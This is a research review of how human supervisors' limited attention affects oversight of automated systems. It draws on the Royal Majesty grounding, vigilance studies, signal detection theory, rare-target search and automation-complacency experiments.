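# Limited attention in human oversight of automated systems: evidence and models

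## What supervising automation requires and how attention is measured

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person sets its goal, monitors it, diagnoses any problems and intervenes when necessary, sometimes by taking over. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, listed jobs of this kind in chemical plants, nuclear power stations, aircraft, ships, urban rail and the monitoring of hospital patients. People now also supervise partly automated cars and software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. A supervisor's mistakes can have very serious consequences, and avoiding them may require absorbing a lot of information quickly, yet for most of a shift nothing happens. Supervisors often pay less attention than safety requires and miss failures they would have caught if they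 had been doing the task by hand.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. The ship's officers thought it was some 17 miles away, in the traffic lanes that lead to Boston. The sea was calm and the visibility good. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

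*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced the error to the GPS antenna cable, which came apart at its connection about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do. It estimated the ship's position from her last known position, heading and speed, with no allowance for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest.

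When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it chirped for one second and then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in very small characters. But it stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch could spend most of his time, and the installer had not connected it to a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for this mark. The officers relied on a different alarm, which sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both positions were calculated from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed and the alarm could not sound.

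The officers could also have found the error by checking a second radio-navigation receiver, the Loran-C. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had done so deliberately. Although the master required a position on the paper chart every hour, the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the electronic map regardless of where the ship actually was.

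On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy. It was probably a different one, which marked a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but the second officer took no action. According to the NTSB, the crew had failed to notice the error for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage.

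The board named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on automation, poor training, defects in the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. Inattention alone therefore does not explain the case.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Twelve years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described much of this pattern in general terms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial process plants. Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

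Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of watchkeeping to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarm is not working. Plants often made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is deciding correctly if it decides faster and takes more factors into account than the person can. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

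Operators take over badly for a different reason, which is lack of practice. Manual skill fades with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may control the process like a beginner. Operators also lack knowledge of the current situation. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this. Operators also tend to be called on when something unusual is wrong and the job demands more skill than normal. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the largest investment in training.

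This argument rests on other people's findings, and it makes stronger claims in some places than in others. The point about logs and the question of who watches the alarm both fit the *Royal Majesty* almost exactly. The half-hour limit fits less well, because a fresh officer took over the bridge every four hours and each one missed the letters on the receiver. Fatigue from watching cannot be the main reason an officer misses something at the start of his watch.

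### Four lapses under similar names

Words like "overreliance" and "complacency" cover several distinct things, and the experiments make little sense unless one keeps them apart.

Vigilance decrement is a decline in how often people detect rare signals, or how quickly they respond, as time on watch increases. For example, a control-room operator might spot a drifting gauge ten minutes into a shift but miss the same drift in the second hour. It also affects people who are not supervising automation, such as a lookout with binoculars.

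Automation complacency is poorer detection of malfunctions when automation does a task than when the person does it by hand. For example, a pilot in a simulator might fly manually while an automatic system looks after the engines, and miss a fault that she catches when she manages the engines herself. This counts as complacency even if it happens in the first minute. An accident cannot strictly demonstrate complacency, because nobody knows how the same crew would have done without the automation. The NTSB did find something close to it on the *Royal Majesty*, where the officers had come to treat a backup alarm as their main source of warning and had stopped looking at the display it was meant to back up.

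Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt, as when nobody compared the GPS with the Loran-C because no alarm had sounded. In an error of commission, a person acts wrongly by following the system's incorrect output, often despite contrary evidence at hand. The chief officer made this kind of error when he relied on an incorrect display and misidentified a radar target as the buoy. He later explained that the display had made visual confirmation unnecessary.

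Another problem is loss of awareness of the system's state, in which the supervisor has a false belief about what the machine is doing or which mode it is in. The officers believed they were steering by satellite. This is a separate problem because it can affect someone who is paying full attention. Nothing on the central console changed when the receiver switched to dead reckoning, so an officer who had watched that console constantly would have been just as mistaken.

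Complacency and automation bias are easier to separate by definition than by cause. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, concluded that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both occur in experts as well as novices. According to the review, complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

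Economists have so far modelled inattention and automation bias separately. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models users whose attention lapses, and *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models bias towards an AI's prediction. This separation is a reasonable way to keep the algebra manageable. But if the review is right, a measure that reduces one problem will often affect the other, and separate models will not show that effect.

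### Autonomy, errors, attention and effort

Four quantities recur in the models and help in interpreting the experiments. Autonomy, π, is the share of situations the system handles without a person, so a person has to intervene in the remaining 1 − π. The error rate, p, is the probability that an output of the system is wrong, and reliability is 1 − p. Achieved attention, m, is the attention a user gives when intervention is needed, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Effort, e, is the amount of checking a person chooses to do, which is a burden to that person.

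π and p are separate measures, though they are easy to confuse because both describe how good the machine is. If a hospital algorithm reads every scan and hands none back, π is 1, but p may still be several per cent. A car that returns control to its driver in every tunnel has a lower π and might make hardly any mistakes on the open road.

The difference between m and e matters just as much, because effort is a choice that does not reliably produce attention. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, yet gave almost no attention to the state of the GPS receiver. m also differs from the attention that rules require. A driver's manual can require full attention, but m is the attention the driver has available when it is needed. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that m falls as π rises, which needs to be tested against evidence.

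Users also differ in whether they know that their own attention is limited. Naive users, unlike sophisticated ones, are unaware of this, perhaps because they overestimate the machine's autonomy or how quickly they could refocus in an emergency. Because they don't expect to be inattentive, they have no reason to guard against inattention or to consider the harm it may cause when deciding whether to buy the system.

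A takeover request is a signal from the system that the supervisor needs to intervene. The supervisor then knows that something needs attention, and what matters is how quickly and how well he or she re-engages. A silent failure comes with no signal, so the supervisor has to notice it, and one who is not looking may never respond.

Experiments and models often study one kind of event, either a request from the system or a silent failure, and get cited for the other. Obidzinski and Oytana introduce their subject with a fatal crash in 2016, which they attribute to a defect in the car's sensors. A car can't be relied on to announce such a defect, because it would need those sensors to detect the trouble. However, they motivate their central assumption with the example of a driver who must respond to a request from the car. An m estimated from responses to requests is likely to be too high for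 silent failures, because the request itself helps draw the driver's attention. Bainbridge's design rule, that "automatic systems should fail obviously", would turn silent failures into announced ones. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver technically gave notice but fell far short of that rule, because its alarm lasted one second and sounded in another room, which for the person on watch was hardly different from no alarm.

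### What the measures miss

Nobody can observe m directly. Researchers infer it from behaviour, and every kind of behaviour they record can mislead.

Overrides are the cheapest to count, since software logs them anyway: how often did the person reject what the system proposed? A low rate looks like rubber-stamping, but it may only mean that the system is right. A little arithmetic shows how bad the ambiguity is. Let d be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake. The override rate is then

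p × d + (1 − p) × f.

If f is zero, a reviewer who catches every error of a system with p = 0.05 overrides 5% of its outputs, and so does a reviewer who misses half the errors of a system with p = 0.10. The log alone is not enough to tell the two reviewers apart; somebody also has to know which outputs were wrong. One solution is the planted error (some papers call it a sentinel task), a known error that the researcher or employer places among real outputs.

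Verification clicks record whether a user opened the source document, the underlying image or the system's reasoning before accepting an output. They measure e more closely than overrides do, but they miss checks that leave no trace, such as a doctor recognising from memory that a dose is wrong, and they count useless checks the same as useful ones. If software on the *Royal Majesty* had logged each hourly fix, the log would have shown diligent verification until the ship ran aground. It would not have shown that the position being checked and the position used to check it came from the same receiver.

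Eye trackers get closer to measuring attention itself for some questions. For example, a driver who has not looked at the road for ten seconds cannot have seen what was on it. But a person can look at a display without noticing what it shows. The officers plotted their fixes using coordinates from the same screen that showed the warning letters, and they testified that they knew what the letters meant and had seen them on earlier occasions. An eye tracker would have recorded regular glances at the right instrument. Gaze data can also understate attention, since people hear engines and feel a ship heel without looking at anything.

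Response time, the interval between a failure or a request and the person's action, suits takeover requests because the request marks a clear starting point. It includes the time taken to notice, understand and act, so a slow response might come from inattention or from sensible caution. A fast response may be poor, since in Bainbridge's account a supervisor who has to act quickly does so on minimal information. People who never respond have no response time, so an average over those who did respond overstates the group's performance, most of all where failures are silent.

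The last measure is the detection rate, the share of failures that the supervisor notices. It is the most direct of the five for silent failures, provided the researcher also counts false alarms, because someone who intervenes constantly will catch everything. The rate depends on the display as well as the person, because the same officer with the same m would have detected a siren but missed two small letters. In the field, failures that nobody noticed often go uncounted, so the total number of failures is unknown.

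In the laboratory, researchers can control how many failures a supervisor has the chance to detect, but they make failures far more common than they are in a working cockpit or control room. If a system failed once in a thousand hours, two-hour sessions would yield on average one failure per five hundred sessions. A supervisor who has just seen the machine fail twice may not watch it the way a ship's officer watches a receiver that has worked for three and a half years.

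## How detection declines with time and with rare failures

A supervisor waiting for a silent failure is looking for a rare event over a long stretch of time. Psychologists have mostly studied the effects of duration and rarity separately. Some experiments keep the signal rate steady and measure how detection changes over an hour or two. Others vary how often signals appear and do not examine the effect of time. People miss more signals as time passes and as signals become rarer, though partly for different reasons, and only some of those reasons are failures of attention.

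### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar and sonar operators tended to miss rare, irregular signals near the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their job, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). British military personnel watched an unmarked clock face for two hours. A single hand moved round it in small equal steps and occasionally made a double step, which they had to report. Detections fell by 10 to 15 per cent in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the remaining 90 minutes. Participants also took longer to respond to the double steps they did notice.

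Mackworth also looked for ways to restore performance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Other laboratories soon found similar declines. In three early data sets with about 30 signals an hour, people at first detected between 67% and 85% of the signals. After 80 to 120 minutes, one group detected about 75% and the other two just over 50%.

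### Drivers watching for hazards

A partly automated car gives its driver a similar job. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. Detection fell steeply and reactions slowed. Drivers found 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also reported a high workload and considerable stress, even though they only had to watch the road.

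The same team then varied how demanding the monitoring task was, using 60 licensed drivers with an average age of about 20. The car drove itself at 60 miles per hour along a straight rural road in fog, past other cars that had stopped at intersections. About 5% of the stopped cars stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. Each stopped car was visible for about a third of a second. A new one appeared every two seconds for some drivers and every four seconds for others, either on alternating sides of the road or on a random side.

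Drivers detected fewer hazards when the cars came faster and when they could not predict the side. Most of the decline over time occurred between the first and second ten-minute periods. Detections fell by 20% over the drive in the hardest condition and by 6% in the easiest, but the sample was too small to establish that the rates of decline differed.

These findings don't show that automation causes the decline, because people who drive manually also become less vigilant. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton later compared the two kinds of driving in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024). All of these results concern silent failures, not takeover requests.

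### Two ways to miss a fault

A detection rate can fall because people have become worse at telling faults from normal events or because they have become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the 1950s, separates these two causes. It assumes that each look at an item gives the observer some amount of evidence that the item is faulty. Faulty items give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The response criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a fault.

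Suppose an inspector has a d′ of 2 and sets her criterion halfway between the averages for sound and faulty items. She catches 84% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 16% of the sound items. An hour later, she catches only 69% of the faults. If her sensitivity has dropped to 1.5 and her criterion hasn't moved, she still raises false alarms on 16% of the sound items. If her sensitivity is unchanged but she now demands stronger evidence, her false-alarm rate falls to 7%. Researchers therefore need the false-alarm rate to tell whether her sensitivity or her criterion changed. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object that vigilance researchers have relied on detection rates, and that common tasks produce too few false alarms to calculate sensitivity and criterion reliably.

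The theory also says where the criterion ought to be. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, an observer should report a fault whenever the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Here p is the share of faulty items, which is the error rate of a supervised system. The formula applies when correct decisions carry no penalty and the observer knows p. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the best criterion lies d′/2 + (ln β)/d′ standard deviations above the average for sound items.

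Suppose an inspector has d′ = 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If half the items are faulty, β is 1 × 1/20 = 0.05, and she should report a fault even on weak evidence. If 1% are faulty, β is 99 × 1/20 = 4.95, and she should report one only on much stronger evidence.

| Share of items that are faulty | β | Share of faults caught | Share of sound items that raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
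| 50% | 0.05 | 99% | 69% |
| 1% | 4.95 | 58% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 49.95 | 17% | 0.2% |

The inspector is equally sensitive and attentive in every row. In the second row, she catches 58% of the faults. She could catch more, but the extra false alarms would do more harm than the misses they prevented. In a batch of 1,000 items with 10 faults, she misses about four and raises about 36 false alarms, which together do as much harm as 120 false alarms. If she kept the lenient criterion from the first row, she would miss almost nothing, but she would raise about 684 false alarms, and the total harm would be nearly six times as high.

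A low detection rate therefore does not prove carelessness. A model in which every miss results from low achieved attention would be wrong about this inspector, whose m is 1 throughout. The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. If stopping the line earns her a reprimand while somebody else suffers from the missed fault, she may treat a miss as only five times as bad as a false alarm. She would then catch 31% of the faults at the same 1% rate. Better eyesight or more rest would not solve this problem, because it would come from her incentives.

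### When targets are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to search cluttered pictures for a tool and varied how often one was present. Observers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They were also much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

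*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, whereas a double step on Mackworth's clock is gone in a moment. The searcher can therefore miss a target by stopping too early. A leading account of the effect has two thresholds: how much evidence the searcher needs to call something a target, and how long the searcher looks before giving up. Both seem to shift when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-movement studies of simulated baggage screening, which found that people look directly at fewer objects in each image when threats are rare.

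The best evidence on sensitivity is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets on 40–60% of trials and one with targets on 1–30%. Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. Rare targets thus lead to a large shift in criterion and less time spent searching, but no consistent loss of sensitivity. The criterion figure doesn't perfectly isolate the first threshold, though, because a person who stops early inspects fewer suspicious objects and so also raises fewer false alarms.

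The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, a pattern that can arise when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Criterion shifts were also about one standard deviation larger in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they were right than in experiments without feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. Since many real screeners get little immediate feedback, the effect on them may be smaller than laboratory results suggest.

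Part of the effect may come from motor habit rather than from perception or judgment. Someone who has pressed the "absent" key a hundred times in a row may press it again before a correct judgment can stop them. In some laboratory tasks, observers caught such mistakes when they could correct their last response. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation in some circumstances, but it is less plausible for a radiologist who spends minutes on a case.

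Real searches can involve far rarer targets than most experiments do. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Missing an item in a game has little consequence, so the percentages do not carry over to airports. But the comparison matters for supervisors, because an overall failure rate of 1% may consist of many kinds of failure that are each much rarer.

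Expertise offers little protection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners miss more targets when targets are rare, and drivers notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. One exception is *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, where neither experts nor novices missed rare lesions more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

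### Whether time on watch lowers sensitivity

Researchers have argued for over sixty years about whether the same analysis applies to time on watch. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded in 1963 that people become less willing to report a signal during a watch, while their sensitivity stays the same. That same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell when people watched for brief pauses in the steady movement of a clock hand. Both results have been replicated, so differences between the tasks must explain the disagreement.

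In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile them by arguing that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In his experiment, when people listened for a tone slightly louder than the previous ones, their sensitivity fell over 45 minutes at 30 tones a minute but not at 15. When they listened for a tone within a burst of noise, sensitivity did not fall at either rate. Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, so the criterion became stricter in each.

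A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to show that the loss of sensitivity was far more general. Across 138 conditions from 42 studies, sensitivity fell by an average of 0.73 standard deviations between the first and last periods of a session. Klein and Feltmate describe a 2016 criticism of this kind of evidence by Thomson, Besner and Smilek. Many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. If they then become more cautious, their hits can fall but their false alarms cannot, and the standard formulas count this as a loss of sensitivity.

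To demonstrate the point, Thomson's team asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals and included a few names of other animals as lures. The lures produced more false alarms. An analysis of all the responses showed falling sensitivity. When the team compared only the targets with the lures, sensitivity no longer fell, but people still became more cautious about responding. Fraulini and colleagues replied that the critique ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree with them and think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity loss entirely.

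Measured sensitivity also falls when an observer simply stops looking for part of the time. Suppose the inspector with 84% hits and 16% false alarms looks away for 18% of the time. Her hits fall to 69% and her false alarms to 13%. Sensitivity computed from these figures is about 1.6 instead of 2, and the criterion appears stricter, although neither changed while she was looking. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied signal strength to separate such lapses from changes in sensitivity and criterion, because a person who is paying attention should hardly ever miss a very strong signal. They found lower sensitivity, greater caution and more lapses. When another group applied the method to a large existing data set, however, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity. The title of a later paper by McCarley and colleagues, cited by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance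 research*, reports changes in bias, lapse rate and guess rate "but not sensitivity".

In the second driving experiment, hits and false alarms both fell. The team reported a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity, which they took as evidence that drivers were overloaded. But they measured sensitivity with a statistic called A′, and simulations by McCarley and colleagues in 2021 showed that A′ falls spuriously whenever people move away from a neutral criterion, even if their true sensitivity is constant. The drivers did miss more hazards, but the experiment is weak evidence that they were less able to tell dangerous cars from safe ones.

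Of the parts of the decrement, m describes lapses best, because during a lapse the person is not taking in the display. Some of the shift in criterion may be learning. People often begin an experiment expecting more signals than they get, and they have good reason to become stricter as they learn how rare signals are. A. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this explanation. In the second driving experiment, 10% of the cars in the practice drive were dangerous, about twice the rate in the real drive. A supervisor who has done the job for years already knows how rare failures are and should show less of this early adjustment.

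### Rival explanations of the decline

The traditional explanation for the decline is that continuous watching depletes a limited mental capacity faster than it recovers. *Individual differences in brain attention networks* calls this the leading theory but notes that "resources" are hard to define precisely. Underload theories instead hold that watching is so monotonous that the mind drifts. A variant keeps the idea of limited capacity but holds that the amount stays the same while people gradually lose control over where it goes. Finally, some researchers argue that observers keep weighing the task against other uses of their minds, and that it seems less worthwhile as time passes without much happening.

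Making the task harder is one way to separate depletion from underload, because extra demands should speed up depletion but relieve boredom. The driving results favour depletion on this test, since faster and less predictable events made detection worse, though they did not clearly make it decline faster. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* did find the faster decline that depletion predicts. Participants had to hold back a habitual key press when a particular item appeared. Their success fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks under high demand but stayed at about 65% under low demand. Critics argue that errors in this kind of task reflect a readiness to respond more than a failure to notice, so the task may be a poor guide to a supervisor who does nothing for an hour.

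Changing people's motivation also tests the depletion theory, because greater interest should not restore a depleted resource. Lupiáñez and colleagues summarise two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest slowed the rise in mind-wandering or media multitasking and reduced the decline in performance. These results fit theories about value and control better than a simple loss of capacity. Mackworth's telephone call also fits those theories, since a brief call is more an interruption than a rest. His finding that urging had no effect is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because telling people to concentrate does not make the task more interesting.

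The drivers' stress and workload ratings are weak evidence for depletion, although they have often been used to support it. Forcing oneself to attend to something dull is unpleasant whether or not it exhausts any capacity. In the second driving experiment, the ratings did not differ between the easy and hard conditions. Lupiáñez and colleagues and Klein and Feltmate both conclude that no single theory accounts for the findings. A model with one falling curve for attention summarizes several processes, and there is no reason to expect rest, higher pay and a more interesting task to change the curve in the same way.

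### Whether the laboratory creates the effect

Peter Hancock, a human-factors researcher, argued in 2013 that experimenters largely create the decrement by making people watch artificial displays. He and three colleagues supported this in 2014 with a task that moved the observer's viewpoint through a realistic three-dimensional scene, where detection stayed stable over time. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) raised a related doubt after reviewing the published experiments on drivers' vigilance. They found little overlap between those tasks and the laboratory decrement.

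Greenlee and colleagues offered their simulated drives as a reply to this objection, because drivers also moved through a three-dimensional scene and their detection still declined. Movement and realistic scenery therefore do not prevent the effect. This answers only part of the objection, because the task still resembled Mackworth's clock more than motorway driving. A stopped car flashed into view every two seconds for 40 minutes, and each driver had 64 hazards to find in one session.

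There is better evidence for the decrement from a task closer to supervisory work. In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 people did surveillance using several simulated drones for two hours, switching between subtasks with help from automation. Their accuracy fell over time on the more demanding surveillance task, especially when the automation was unreliable. They also relied less on the automation for that task as the session went on, so their errors did not increase simply because they were relying on it more.

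Evidence from real roads is harder to interpret. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues gave drivers a detection task in four partly automated cars, but noted that researchers had not yet shown that it accurately measures vigilance in such driving. A detection task also gives drivers regular signals to respond to, which a reliable car does not. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to the supervisor's actual situation by having the automation fail only once.

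## How attention shifts away from automation that usually works

Most supervisors have other work to do, unlike Mackworth's observers, who only had to watch. A pilot whose engines run under automatic control still has to steer, manage the fuel and communicate with the ground, and the automation is there partly to free her for those jobs. Experiments on automation complacency therefore usually give people several tasks at once, let a machine do one of them, and count how many of its failures they notice. People tend to miss far more failures when they have other tasks than when they only have to watch the machine. Researchers disagree about how much this depends on the machine's reliability, and about whether "complacency" is a good name for it.

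### An early experiment that found little

In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone tried to produce complacency in a two-hour air traffic control simulation. Some participants had an automated aid that advised them about possible collisions. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. Prinzel (2002) reports in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* that these participants responded slowly to the first failure and faster to the second. If a good record makes people careless, they should have missed both.

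Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh thought the session had been too short and the participants had had only one thing to do. The first reason is weak, because their own participants also spent two hours on the task, spread over four sessions, and the effect appeared within about 20 minutes. The second reason has much better support.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simplified flight simulation with three tasks. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred in one window. In another, they pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at a set level. A third window showed four temperature and pressure gauges, and a computer program handled most of this task.

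Each gauge had a pointer that normally wavered around the middle. In every 10-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments, and each one shifted a pointer away from the middle. When the program detected the shift, a red warning light came on and the program corrected the fault in four seconds. When the program failed to detect it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the participant did not respond within 10 seconds, the fault cleared itself and counted as a miss.

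Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for 10 minutes. They then completed 12 blocks with the program looking after the gauges:

- For six people, the program caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block, a reliability of 87.5%.
- For another six, it caught 9 of the 16 in every block, or 56.25%.
- For the other twelve, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes.

People with the alternating program detected about 82% of its failures, compared with about 33% for people with a constant program. The difference was statistically clear only after the first block, and it remained so in all the later ones. For the last two blocks, the experimenters shut the program off, which left all 16 malfunctions to the participant. Those who had worked with a constant program improved but did not catch up with the others.

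Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, also ran an experiment in which the gauges were the only task. Participants then caught nearly every failure, whether or not the program's reliability was constant. Trusting the program therefore leads people to miss its failures only when they also have other tasks to do.

Given the 10-second limit, we can use the detection rates to estimate how often a person looks at the gauges. Suppose the person looks at regular intervals, takes in all four gauges at once and never overlooks a shifted pointer. If they look every T seconds, where T is at least 10, they catch 10/T of the failures. A detection rate of 33% then corresponds to one look every 30 seconds, and 82% to one about every 12 seconds. Looking every 30 seconds is not obviously negligent for someone who is also steering with a joystick.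 Moray and Inagaki have objected that nobody can call such monitoring deficient without first working out how often the person ought to look.

The misses still had consequences, which the table estimates for an average 10-minute block, using a detection rate of 33% for both constant programs and 82% for the alternating one.

| Program's reliability | Malfunctions the program caught | Left to the person | Caught by the person | Missed by both |
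|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 87.5% | 14 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Constant, 56.25% | 9 | 7 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Alternating | 11.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 |

The alternating program was less reliable on average than the better constant one, but fewer malfunctions got past both it and its supervisor. This result doesn't justify using worse machines, because a supervisor who caught 82% of the 87.5% program's failures would let through only about 0.4 malfunctions per block.

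The 33% may partly reflect participants' obedience to instructions. The experimenters told them that the gauges were automated and that they should therefore focus on the other two tasks, but also warned that the program was not completely reliable and needed supervision. Everyone heard the same instructions, so obedience cannot explain the gap between the groups, but it may have lowered detection overall.

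Both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates under manual control, so people with a constant program did worse than they had by hand. But nobody did all three tasks by hand for two hours, and detection might have declined somewhat even without the program.

### Reliability and consistency

The two constant groups did not differ significantly, a result that later accounts often omit. A program that missed 7 of 16 malfunctions apparently got no more attention than one that missed 2.

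Parasuraman and his co-workers had expected consistency to matter, drawing on what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. On this view, people form an impression of a device when they first encounter it and do not reconsider while it keeps behaving the same way, even if it performs poorly. The team predicted that the groups would start out alike and then diverge, and they did. However, the researchers inferred these impressions from behaviour and did not measure them.

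The rarity of failures cannot explain why people did better with the alternating program. They had an average of 4.5 failures per block to find, while people with the 56.25% program had 7 and did much worse.

Part of the explanation may be that participants saw too few of the failures to judge the program's reliability accurately. A missed failure cleared itself after 10 seconds and left no trace. At a detection rate of 33%, a person supervising the 56.25% program would notice only two or three of its seven failures in each block. If that person also noticed all nine of its successes, the program would seem about 80% reliable. People who pay too little attention can therefore miss the evidence that they should pay more. This does not explain why people supervising the alternating program did not have the same problem, unless the change from a good block to a bad one was noticeable enough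 to make them look.

The experiment could also easily have missed a substantial effect of the level of reliability, because each constant group had only six people. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological experiment.

Other experiments did find an effect of reliability level. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) varied reliability and found that people detected more failures when it was lower, although even then they did worse than people who monitored by hand. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), working independently with a similar flight simulation, also found fewer detections at constant high reliability than at constant low reliability. In two studies by Bailey (2004), more realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's ability to monitor. The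 original null result probably reflects a small sample more than a real absence of effect.

Monitoring also depends on whether the automation's reliability is constant. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) compared a program with a constant reliability of 87.5% with one whose reliability alternated, and again found poor monitoring only with the constant one. Prinzel used the same schedules with 30 people, most of them student pilots, and told them to give all three tasks equal attention. The constant program still led to worse monitoring, so the effect does not depend on telling people to concentrate elsewhere. The gap was smaller, though. Prinzel's score, the average of the hit rate and the proportion of correct non-responses, was 0.77 with constant reliability and 0.86 with alternating reliability. If participants raised almost no false alarms, these scores correspond to detecting about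 54% and 71% of the failures.

These findings give qualified support to the assumption that attention falls as a system becomes more autonomous. The experiments cannot separate autonomy from accuracy, because the person had to handle every malfunction the program missed. A lower detection rate at higher reliability does not measure lost attention alone, because rarer failures also make people more cautious about reporting them. A curve in which achieved attention depends only on autonomy also leaves out consistency, which had the larger effect in the original experiment.

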